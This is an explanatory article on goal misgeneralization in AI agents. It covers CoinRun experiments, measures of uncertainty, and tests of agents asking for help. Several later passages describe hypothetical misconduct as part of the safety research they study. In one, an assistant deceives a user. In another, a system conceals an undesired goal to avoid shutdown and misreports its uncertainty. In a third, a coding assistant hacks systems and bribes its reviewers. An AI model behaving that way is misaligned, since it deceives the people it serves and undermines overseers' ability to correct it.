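# Whether an agent can detect ambiguity in its own learned goal

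## What is a learned goal, and when is it ambiguous?

In machine learning, a learned goal is ambiguous when the feedback used to train a system fits two or more goals that call for different actions in some situation the feedback never covered. The system may end up with any of the goals that fit. It can then perform well in familiar conditions but skilfully pursue the wrong goal when conditions change. As one safeguard, AI safety researchers have proposed systems that detect ambiguity in their own goals and then ask a person, hand over the decision or act cautiously. Whether a trained system can detect this ambiguity is an open question, because the same training shapes both its goal and any sense of doubt it has.

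Much of the work on this question comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, observes its surroundings and acts, and a *reward function* written by the designers gives the outcomes a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's *policy*, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which outputs a probability for each available action. The reward function is not part of the policy and affects it only through training, so a finished agent can run without it.

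### CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps, and only the coin earns any reward. Software generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many as its designers like and gains little from memorizing any one level.

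The *intended goal*, which the designers want the agent to learn, is to collect the coin. But because the coin is always at the right end in training, a policy that ran to the right end and ignored coins would earn the same reward. Running to the right end is a *proxy goal*, which matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

To find out which of the two an agent learns, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million time steps, then ran them on levels where the coin was at a random, reachable spot. (Such a difference between training and use is called a *distribution shift*.) In training the agents reliably reached the coin. On the altered levels they still cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, picking it up only when it was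 in the way. Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure. A later version of their work calls it *goal misgeneralization*, now the usual term, which means competently pursuing a proxy goal in situations where it differs from the intended goal.

A low score alone would not establish this, since an agent that fell into the lava or froze would also score badly. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, therefore compared a trained agent with a blind baseline that only moves right, with random jumps and drops. On 50,000 levels with relocated coins, the trained agent got the coin 59.13 percent of the time and the baseline 55.50 percent. The gap of 3.6 points may exist only because the trained agent is better at surviving monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also concluded that their agent was ignoring the coin,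 because its reward hardly changed when they made the coin invisible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the proxy and the intended goal can be told apart from levels where they cannot. It also scores each policy against the proxy goal, to confirm that a poor result comes from pursuing the proxy and not from incompetence.

"Run to the right end" only roughly describes what the agents learned. The agents that Koch and colleagues trained have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps guide training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The team then built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An actor with the same target as the critic would have stopped at the wall or gone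 back to it, but the trained actor kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases. A single reward for the coin had produced a critic that predicted the most reward at the wall and an actor that simply moved right. At least three goals therefore fitted the training levels: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. The team found the third only by testing levels with a wall the character could pass through.

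### What counts as the learned goal

The *learned goal* of a policy is the goal that best describes what it competently pursues. Koch and colleagues call this the behavioral objective. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing one helps to predict what it does. The goal need not be represented anywhere inside the network. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a stricter notion, an internally represented goal, which a policy has if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The CoinRun agent might be a bundle of reflexes and still have a learned goal in Dennett's looser sense. The difference matters for detection because such an agent has no explicit goal that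 it could inspect for doubt.

Koch and colleagues also gave a formal version. Suppose R is the reward function and R′ a proxy for it. An agent trained on R misgeneralizes if, after a distribution shift, it earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize R′. They test whether it appears to optimize R′ by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. For the agent explanation, they assign a prior probability to each reward function in a list of possible ones, then calculate how likely the observed path would be if something were pursuing one of them with occasional random slips. Under the device explanation, the path comes from a fixed table that maps each observation to an action, again with slips. When the reward is low, the failure is goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation fits better and a breakdown of the system if the device explanation does.

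They tried this on constructed paths in a small grid, where the target was a single square. The method put the probability of a goal-directed agent at 0.9999 for paths that headed competently to where the target used to be, and at 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The two cases are clearly separated, but the researchers had designed the paths to show that difference. They concede that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun itself, the claim that the agent has learned to run right is still a judgement based on watching its behaviour.

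Shah and colleagues offered a broader definition that covers any learning system, including ones with no reward function in the reinforcement-learning sense. They call a goal consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if the behaviour there amounts to doing that task well. Several goals can be consistent at once, and in training the coin and the right end both are. A model is *capable* of a task if a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The requirement of capability is an addition to the earlier definition. It excludes an agent that ignores the coin because it could not have fetched it anyway. (How much tuning counts as "a little" is left open, and the authors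 describe this part of the definition as provisional.)

Ngo and colleagues give a reason to distinguish wrong goals from incompetence. Suppose an agent plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the scoring component is biased, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result.

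These definitions date from 2021 and 2022, and current work largely keeps them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the designers write down the wrong reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct. Since then, the experiments have grown larger and the question has changed. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and examines whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict how an agent will behave there.

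### Ambiguity, uncertainty, confidence and asking

Discussions of whether an agent can notice the problem often run together four separate things.

Ambiguity in the training signal is a property of the data, so it exists before an agent has learned anything and remains whichever goal the agent learns. Shah and colleagues illustrate this without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, from two of her past choices. It assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night. Both times she took a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop, some of them cheaper and some of them by day. If c, s and n are the weights on cost, stops and night, her choices reduce to three conditions: 3c ≥ s, n ≥ c + s, and c + n ≥ s. Her true weights, −1, −5 and −3, satisfy all three, but so do 1, −5 and 2, which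 would describe someone who enjoys expensive night flights.

An agent has *goal uncertainty* when it spreads probability over several candidate goals. An assistant that kept both sets of weights and considered them equally likely would have it, while one that stored only the second set would not. *Action confidence* is how strongly a policy favours the action it chooses, for instance a probability of 0.98 on "jump". *Asking for help* is behaviour in which the agent hands a decision to an overseer or requests information instead of acting alone.

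In CoinRun each of the four can turn up without the rest, if one counts low action confidence as the warning sign:

| Agent and situation | Ambiguous training data | Goal uncertainty | Low action confidence | Asks for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard agent, coin moved to the middle of the level | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent trained with coins everywhere, with fixed even odds on "coin" and "right end" that it never updates; coin at the right end | No | Yes | No | No |
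| Agent trained with coins everywhere, at a ledge where two different jumps serve equally well | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent trained with coins everywhere, built to call an overseer at random moments | No | No | No | Yes |

Researchers have trained only the standard agent, and the other three are constructed cases. The "No" under low action confidence in its row comes from an experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which let an agent of this kind request help whenever its action confidence fell. The agent rarely asked for help at the relocated coin and mostly asked after reaching the right wall.

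Low action confidence is therefore a doubtful proxy for goal uncertainty, and an agent can also act confidently while uncertain about its goal. An agent undecided between "coin" and "right end" should still run right with full confidence on ordinary levels, where both goals require the same actions. Its uncertainty affects its behavior only when the coin is somewhere other than the right end.

Suppose a monster in CoinRun turned left or right at random. No amount of training would let the agent predict the next turn, so its confidence might drop near every such monster. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and the kind that more data would remove epistemic. Doubt about whether the coin or the wall earns the reward is epistemic. An alarm that didn't distinguish the two would go off near these monsters even if the agent had no doubt about its goal.

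Further data resolves the ambiguity only if it includes levels where the candidate goals call for different actions and the agent learns which goal is rewarded. Another million levels with the coin at the right end would not help. A few varied levels may be enough. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of training levels and saw agents skip the coin less often as the share rose. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere in it. However, it is hard to know beforehand which variation to include. Some ambiguity also remains whatever the data. If every coin were worth two points instead of one, the best behaviour would be the same, so behaviour cannot distinguish the two reward functions. Koch and colleagues, following earlier work by Amin and Singh, separate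 this harmless ambiguity from the only kind that matters for safety, in which the candidate goals would call for different actions in some situation.

### An unclear instruction is a different problem

Ambiguity in an instruction is easy to confuse with ambiguity in the goal an agent learned in training. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. Her history fits "arrange meetings the way Alice prefers" and "book restaurants" equally well. If she asks for a meeting with Bob after the pandemic begins and doesn't say where, her request is ambiguous, and a good assistant would ask whether she wants to meet in person or online. But even if she clearly asks for a video call, an assistant whose learned goal is "book restaurants" still steers her toward a restaurant.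 In the example, it does this by falsely telling her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

Skill at clarifying instructions would not have exposed the fault, because the fault was not in the instruction. Asking questions can itself be a misgeneralized goal. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6.

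### The proposal

Shah and colleagues list this safeguard among possible remedies and call it "maintaining uncertainty". Ordinary training settles on one function that performs well on the data. They suggest representing all the functions that perform well and deferring to humans wherever those functions disagree. In CoinRun, such an agent would keep both "coin" and "right end" as possible goals, run right as long as that served both, and stop when it saw a coin on a platform halfway along. It could then ask an overseer, hand over the controls, or choose a cautious course that does tolerably well under both goals.

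Armstrong and colleagues built something close to this. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward information. An algorithm compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two and collected the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. Another version showed a person one image for each candidate and asked them to pick one. After further training on the chosen reward, it collected the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels.

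The method did improve results, and asking worked better than hedging. But the algorithm is proprietary and its owners ran the test, so the result is hard for outsiders to check. The agent also needed to see levels with relocated coins before it had a second hypothesis to ask about, so the experiment does not show that an agent can find the ambiguity from its training levels alone.

Shah and colleagues themselves expected problems with the general scheme beyond the amount of computation it needs. If the agent acts only when every function that fits the data agrees, it may be too conservative to be useful, since almost anything new will score badly under some function that fits. If it averages over the functions instead, its behaviour depends heavily on the prior, the weight each function receives before any data come in. An agent whose prior gave "collect the coin" almost no weight would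 run past the coin much as the standard agent does.

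## Why would an agent with the wrong goal fail to notice?

An agent can defer when its candidate goals disagree only if it still has more than one candidate. The main objection to the safeguard is that ordinary training leaves an agent with a single goal and no sign that others fitted the data equally well. The argument has five steps:

1. When several goals fit the training signal, training settles on one of them.
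2. The trained network keeps mainly the information that helped it earn reward.
3. Any internal sign of uncertainty, such as low action confidence, comes from that same network.
4. Where the candidate goals diverge, the goal that the agent learned still recommends a clear course of action.
5. So the agent's confidence stays high, and it does not ask for help.

Trinh and colleagues come close to stating the whole argument. They conclude that their agents failed to ask for help in time because the agents' internal representations left out the coin, and that any unsupervised method for deciding when to ask, if added to an already trained agent, will be "fundamentally limited". Shah and colleagues say that which solution training settles on depends on the model's *inductive biases* (its built-in leanings toward some solutions) and on chance, such as the random settings a network starts with.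 An online essay, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, argues more broadly that there is no formal connection between the reward used to train a network and the objective it ends up with.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the claim about training. Suppose two goals have the same best policies throughout training, but in some situation outside it, pursuing the second gives very poor results by the standard of the first. If the training method does not favor some agents over others when all perform optimally in training, it may produce an agent that pursues the second goal in that situation. Real training methods do favor some of these agents, so the proof shows only that good performance in training cannot rule out the wrong goal, not how often the wrong goal turns up.

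### Goal uncertainty and action uncertainty in numbers

Suppose a learner starts with even odds on two goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the wall". On every training level, the character reaches the right end and gets the reward there. Both goals predict this equally well, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1 each time, and after 100,000 levels they are still 50:50. The remaining uncertainty, measured by entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, is −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit.

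As an invented example, a policy trained on the same levels might give "go right" a probability of 0.97 and its only alternative, "jump", a probability of 0.03. The policy's entropy is then −(0.97 log₂ 0.97 + 0.03 log₂ 0.03), or about 0.19 bits. This measures doubt about the next move, which more training of the same kind can push toward zero. The data would still warrant 1 bit of doubt about which goal is right.

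If the coin is instead on a platform overhead, so that reaching it takes a jump, a policy that ignores the coin still gives "go right" a probability of 0.97, and an alarm set to trigger below 0.90 does not trigger. Another agent has kept both goals, picks one at random with even odds, and acts on it with the same 3 percent of slips. It goes right with probability 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.5, so its action entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.19 bits come from the slips and 0.81 from uncertainty about the goal.

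On an ordinary level, this two-goal agent also moves right with probability 0.97, and the same subtraction gives zero. It therefore shows doubt only when the coin is misplaced, which is when an overseer would want to know. The ordinary policy has an entropy of 0.19 bits in both cases.

A single informative level would nearly settle which goal is correct. If the character touches a coin mid-level and a reward follows, and each goal predicts rewards with 99 percent reliability, the odds move to 99:1 in favor of the coin and uncertainty about the goal drops to about 0.08 bits.

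### What no alarm can recover

The example assumed that the policy takes no account of the coin. If the coin has also left no mark on the network's internal representation, a cleverer way of reading that representation will not help. Information theory has a theorem for this, the *data processing inequality*. Let C be the position of the coin, Z the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, and U any uncertainty signal calculated from Z. Write I(C;Z) for the mutual information between C and Z, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Since the coin can affect U only by way of Z,

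I(C;U) ≤ I(C;Z).

The extreme case is easy to prove. For any alarm that reads Z,

P(alarm | C) = Σ P(alarm | Z) × P(Z | C), summed over the values of Z.

If the coin makes no difference to Z, then P(Z | C) is the same wherever the coin is, and so is the sum. So if two sets of levels differ only in where the coin is, an alarm that goes off on 5 percent of one set also goes off on 5 percent of the other. Moving the threshold or using a larger alarm changes both rates by the same amount.

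The theorem covers only signals that pass through Z, so it does not apply to a detector that sees the raw image. Inside the network, each layer has at most as much information as the layer before it, so information about the coin may survive in an early layer after the last one has lost it. The action probabilities come at the very end, which makes them the worst place to look. Networks also compute with finely graded numbers, which may hold faint traces of things the policy never uses. A detector could then recover the coin in principle, though probably only if someone trained it to interpret the trace. When people say a network has discarded the coin, they often mean only that the coin is hard to find there.

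Armstrong and colleagues note that the rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right end are equal on every training level. If the designers had rewarded the right end instead, with the same initial random settings, training would have produced an identical network. So nothing inside the agent can reveal which goal the designers meant.

This limit applies to every learner, including a perfect Bayesian one. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase there. The robot's training data fit breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the most it can do is recognize that the question is open and ask. Likewise, the learner with 50:50 odds knows no more about the right answer than the ordinary policy does, but it has kept a record that two answers are possible.

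### Small networks and broadly trained ones

For a small network that learns everything from one reward signal, the evidence supports most of the argument. In the maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then chose between pairs of objects. They tended to follow shape more than colour. Preferences learned in a first round of training often persisted through a second round with a different target. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents put much less value on the new feature. These tendencies in how training shapes goals don't depend on what a designer might have wanted.

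An agent may not settle neatly on one goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid where apples earned reward, monsters reduced it, and shields protected against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though not as single-mindedly as it could have. Its learned goal lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". Such a blend is still a fixed preference, and the agent would have no more reason to question it than a pure one. The training data were even sufficient to distinguish the two goals, since no shield ever earned a reward.

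The claim that a network keeps mainly what earned it reward is plausible for these agents because little else shapes what they learn. But designers can add other training objectives. Shah and colleagues studied one agent that also had to predict a partner bot's position, so training pushed its network to track the partner whether or not doing so earned reward.

Language models, by contrast, learn to predict an enormous range of text before anyone trains them on a specific task, so they can represent "coin" and "wall" long before a reward favours either. Plaut makes the related point that situations new relative to a language model's later training may be well covered by its initial training. This is where the argument is most likely to fail for a broadly trained system, although a system that can represent two goals may still not be in doubt between them.

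An agent's internal signals come from its own network almost by definition, which does no harm if the network has kept the information that matters. Some proposals avoid depending on one network. For instance, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a learner that asks for help when several plausible models disagree.

There is good evidence that a learned goal still gives an agent clear guidance in new situations. In the maze study, the researchers tested agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training, with 100 runs per pairing. They scored each object for each agent and predicted the agent's choice from the difference between the scores. They correctly predicted the preferred object in held-out pairs 89.73 percent of the time. Nothing in the training required choices this consistent. However, the measure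 counts only which object the agent chose more often, so a consistent 55:45 preference scores as well as 97:3. The result is better evidence that the agents' goals are coherent than that the agents are highly confident.

The agent with the partner bot is a stronger case. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that the partner knew, and it learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A detector for confusion would be more likely to catch the upside-down agent, which does little harm, than the one competently following the wrong bot.

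The conclusion that confidence stays high needs some qualification even for small agents. Plaut reports follow-up work on CoinRun in which one of the two best methods was asking for help whenever the top action probability fell below a threshold, although no method had more than moderate success. So action confidence is of some use there, but it is a weak signal and can come late.

### Three reasons for staying silent

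An agent may fail to flag an ambiguous goal because it cannot represent the alternative. This appears to be true of the trained CoinRun agent. If it has no usable representation of a coin, it can't consider whether the coin matters, and adjusting its confidence scores would not give it that representation. More varied training might help, as might a detector with access to information the agent leaves out.

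An agent may also be able to represent both goals while its confidence reflects only the one it learned. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the data fit two goals, predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different verdicts on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. A system that had learned to predict the engineer might be 97 percent sure of the verdict "correct" on such code, and the engineer would give that verdict. Its confidence would be accurate for the goal it learned, so it would not reveal that the goal was wrong.

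An agent can notice that its circumstances have changed and still pursue the wrong goal. The proofs by Friedl and colleagues concern idealized agents that respond optimally to changes in their environment, such as a weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind" and starts to estimate the wind from its other measurements. Even these agents can misgeneralize. An equally adaptable CoinRun agent whose goal was to reach the wall would notice that the coin had moved, work out that this made no difference to its route, and keep running toward the wall.

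*Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, on the Alignment Forum, is more hopeful. It argues that an AI capable of real scientific work would see, when it first found a misplaced coin, that two hypotheses fit its past evidence. The AI would give them roughly equal odds, try each or ask a person, and update on the result. This depends on whether the AI treats its own goal as an unknown to investigate. The planner that Ngo and colleagues describe can be very uncertain about the outcomes it predicts but take its scoring of them for granted. Scientific skill improves the predictions. To investigate the scores as well, the AI must already care about what its designers meant, which is a large part of what they were trying to achieve.

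Knowledge of the right goal can be in a part of the agent that doesn't control its actions. In an actor-critic agent, for example, the trained actor chooses actions without using the critic. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the later version of the CoinRun study by Koch and colleagues, notes that such an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

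Language-model agents might also come to doubt their goals by reasoning about them, though the arguments for and against this are conjectural. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that a sufficiently capable agent may stop acting on habit, reason deliberately about its top-level goals, and find large uncertainties there. This reasoning would take the agent outside its training conditions, so its outcome is hard to predict. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that training meant to align an AI may prevent such doubt, either by suppressing any reasoning that makes the AI doubt its values or by teaching it to accept uncertainty about ethics in general without applying that uncertainty to itself.

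Some indirect evidence suggests that training can distort a signal of doubt without destroying it. Plaut and his co-workers gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from 5 datasets. In the models tuned for chat, the probability placed on the chosen answer was a poor estimate of its chance of being right. But right answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this correlation was stronger in more capable models. Each question had a single correct answer, so the study measured doubt about facts, and doubt about a goal may behave differently.

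Finally, an agent may know that its goal differs from the intended one and not say so. Shah and colleagues imagine two very knowledgeable systems, one that does its task as intended and one that has an undesired goal and knows that its operators may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training, so training on behaviour cannot favour the honest one. They also imagine a programming assistant that wants people to accept its code changes, by whatever means. It is never unsure of this goal. It writes useful code until it is confident that it can hack other systems unnoticed, and then uses stolen money to bribe its reviewers.

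Concealment is the most dangerous of the three possibilities, but it also leaves more inside the network to find. The data processing inequality is no obstacle here, because the system must represent the difference between its own goal and the intended one in order to hide it. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for this knowledge with tools that read a model's internal computation, or with other models that share its weights. They add that training against such tools might produce a model that deceives them as well. (Whether language models can report a trained goal when nothing motivates them to hide it is a separate empirical question.)

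### Would a misaligned agent ask for help?

A safeguard that relies on an agent asking for help may fail if the agent hides that it has the wrong goal. An agent that understands its situation has a reason to hide this, because asking for help invites correction, which would get in the way of its goal.

Plaut, who co-wrote the CoinRun study in which agents could ask for help, concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. But he intends asking as part of alignment training, which may continue after deployment, rather than as a monitor to catch misaligned agents at that stage. Designers would build the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, which would give it an incentive to ask, since the answers tell it more about that objective.

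The reply is persuasive about timing, because an agent has a motive to hide its doubts only once it has a goal that correction would threaten. Before that, asking is an easy way to learn what earns reward, and the answers can supply the kind of data that CoinRun training lacked. Since the maze agents kept much of what they had learned first, an early start is probably important. The defence weakens if training continues after deployment, because by then the agent may have settled on a goal and understood that asking could lead to that goal being corrected.

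The reply is weaker on how the agent becomes uncertain. Designers could write the uncertainty into the algorithm, as an explicit reward posterior that the agent must consult before acting, though this has its own difficulties. Or they could train a network to ask and hope that the habit reflects real doubt about its goal. But asking would then be a learned behaviour, which can misgeneralize like any other. The network might learn to ask only when it encounters the kinds of unusual input that its trainers included.

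Rewarding an agent for asking for clarification when a coin is misplaced would at least create training pressure for a small network to represent coins. But training on those levels with correct feedback would also teach the agent directly that the coin is the goal. The added value of training it to ask depends on whether it would also ask about ambiguities that its designers didn't anticipate.

Friedl and colleagues study a system that learns to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. They show that training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, provided that it would make some elsewhere and the training method does not favor some agents over others when all perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable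 pattern, every fully capable agent becomes such a predictor.

By analogy, an agent that has learned to say "I am unsure what my goal is" may have learned to say it when an overseer would expect to hear it. The analogy is loose, because the theorems concern questions about the outside world, not the agent's own goal. And where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result shows only that success isn't certain, and Plaut doesn't claim that it is.

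*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that even coarse attempts to shape a learned objective, such as making it averse to risk, could fail because nothing formal ties the objective to the training. A disposition to ask when in doubt is also a coarse trait, so attempts to instil it could fail for the same reason. The maze study is some evidence that training and goals are not completely disconnected. It simulated how a few hidden variables would change over the course of training and used them to predict an agent's preferences between objects, with good accuracy even for types of training the method had not been fitted to. If the link between training and goals is that regular in larger systems, designers might be able to instil a disposition to ask, but the evidence so far comes from small agents in 8-by-8 mazes.

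Plaut's example of the approach is a theoretical learner that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. It provably does almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The guarantee assumes that the learner can measure exactly how similar any two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. This assumption matters in CoinRun because if the learner measured similarity using the features of a policy that ignores the coin, a level with a misplaced coin would look just like an ordinary one, and the learner would not ask for help.

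The CoinRun experiments do not test the reply either. They add a mentor to a policy that has already finished training, and the agent learns nothing from one episode to the next. Plaut lists learning from the mentor's demonstrations as future work.

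## What happened when game-playing agents could ask for help?

Trinh and colleagues tested several ways for an agent to decide when to ask for help, including asking whenever its action confidence fell. If low confidence were a reliable sign of a wrong goal, a CoinRun agent following this rule would ask as it approached a misplaced coin, before running past it. To their knowledge, nobody had previously studied asking for help as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

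The researchers trained two agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The *weak agent* practised on ordinary levels and learned to run to the right. The *expert* practised on levels where the coin could be anywhere, and it stood in for a human overseer. The researchers had the weak agent play levels with relocated coins. At each time step, a rule decided whether the weak agent would act alone or ask the expert to choose the action for that step only. Collecting the coin earned 10 points and every other ending earned nothing. Each experiment covered 1,000 seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its levels.

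Asking for help takes an overseer's time. How much that matters compared with a mistake depends on the application, so the researchers did not penalize asking in the reward. Instead, they recorded the *ask-for-help percentage*, the share of time steps on which the agent asked. If two rules for when to ask have the same percentage, the one that lets the agent collect more coins is better.

### Five measures of confidence

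The weak agent's network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Trinh and colleagues built five triggers from these numbers. Two made the agent ask for help when its highest probability or highest logit fell below a threshold. Two more did this for the probability or logit of the action it had picked, which isn't always the most probable one because the policy samples actions according to their probabilities. The fifth made the agent ask when the entropy of the distribution rose above a threshold.

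The researchers set the thresholds by running the weak agent on ordinary levels and recording these values at every step. For example, one threshold was the 20th percentile of the agent's highest probability, which it fell below on a fifth of those steps. On the altered levels, the agent then asked for help whenever its highest probability was below that threshold.

A threshold at a given percentile produced almost exactly that percentage of requests on the altered levels. On ordinary levels this would be true by construction. If the new levels had made the agent less sure of itself overall, it would have crossed the threshold more often than before, but moving the coin left the overall frequency of low confidence about where it was. (The comparison is slightly inexact, because the expert's moves change the agent's path.)

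With each of the five triggers, the agent collected more coins than the weak agent did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and there was no significant difference between the triggers. But in individual runs the agent asked mainly at the far right wall and rarely at the coin. The researchers suggest that it may register at the wall that the level has not ended with the usual reward. Its action probabilities could also be spread out there simply because it had little or no practice at standing by the wall with no coin, since training levels ended when it touched the coin at the right end. Either way, it is asking after it has already missed the coin. Help that lasts one step is also of little use at the wall, because the weak agent's next move is likely to be to the right again. To get back to a coin half a level away, the agent would have to keep asking for most of the way.

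### Anomaly detection and random asking

Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect unusual observations directly, using Deep SVDD. This method trains a separate neural network to map observations from ordinary levels into as small a sphere as possible. The farther a new observation lands from the centre, the higher its anomaly score, and the agent asks for help if the score passes a threshold. One version of the detector received the raw game image, and the other received the weak agent's internal features, which are the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its policy network.

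The version that used internal features clearly outperformed the confidence triggers, while the raw-image version barely did. The researchers suggest that the raw-image version struggled because a coin takes up far fewer pixels than backgrounds, ground colours and monsters.

The researchers then compared all of these methods with a random rule, under which the agent asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. The random rule significantly outperformed the confidence triggers and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. It probably beat the confidence triggers because its requests came throughout the level, so some brought in the expert before the agent had passed the coin. The detector that used internal features also spread its requests over the level, but the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

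Score gains from asking for help are poor evidence that the agent detected any ambiguity, because some moves from a competent expert raise the score whether or not they come at sensible times. To judge detection, we need to look at when the agent asks.

### Two policies trained on the altered levels

The anomaly detectors might have matched random asking because no rule could do much better. To check, the researchers used the altered levels to train two policies, called *skylines*, for deciding when to ask. At every step, a skyline chooses between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One skyline received the raw image and the other received only the weak agent's internal features. Neither is a practical safeguard, because designers who had the altered levels in advance could train the agent on them instead.

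Both skylines did far better than every earlier method, and better than the expert playing alone on the kind of levels it had trained on. Trinh and colleagues don't explain how a mixture could beat the expert. One possibility is that the expert was itself imperfect and the skylines learned which agent to trust in which situation. The two skylines asked at very different moments:

| Skyline's input | Asked with the coin present | Asked with the coin absent |
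| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Weak agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

(Every level contains a coin, so "absent" presumably means out of view.)

The image skyline asked for help consistently when the coin appeared in the middle of a level, and never when no coin was visible. This is the behaviour the safeguard needs, and it required little help. At a request rate of 11.4 percent, a coin that stayed in view for 50 steps would prompt about six requests.

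The feature skyline asked for help near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. In a sizable share of its training levels, the coin was on a ledge, so a few expert moves there often ended at the coin. The skyline could benefit from the expert's knowledge of the coin's location without having that knowledge itself. In effect, it also learned a proxy goal, since asking at ledges would stop working if the coins were always on flat ground.

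### Does the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features leave out the coin, and the feature skyline is the best evidence for this. The confidence triggers and Deep SVDD might just be bad at extracting what the features contain. The skyline, by contrast, was rewarded for every coin the pair of agents collected, so training favored using any readily available information about the coin, but it learned to rely on ledges instead. This also agrees with the earlier finding by Koch and colleagues that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the reward their agents predicted.

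It is not proof, however. PPO trained the weak agent on images that plainly contained a coin, and the agent learned to ignore the coin because running right was enough. The same algorithm trained the feature skyline, and asking at ledges was very nearly enough, so the skyline could likewise have ignored a faint trace of the coin in the features. The skyline also received only one late layer, and more information about the coin might survive in earlier layers.

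The percentages alone also can't show whether the network registers coins as well as ledges. The feature skyline asked for help less than half as often with the coin present as with it absent. It received only the features, so they must differ on average between the two conditions. The likely cause is the scenery, if ledges are more common in views without a coin. A cleaner test would compare the features for pairs of images that are identical except for the coin. Another would train a classifier to locate the coin from the features. Trinh and colleagues report neither test.

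These results also come from only one weak agent. The 1,000 seeds varied only the levels it played, and a second training run might have produced a network that retained more information about the coin.

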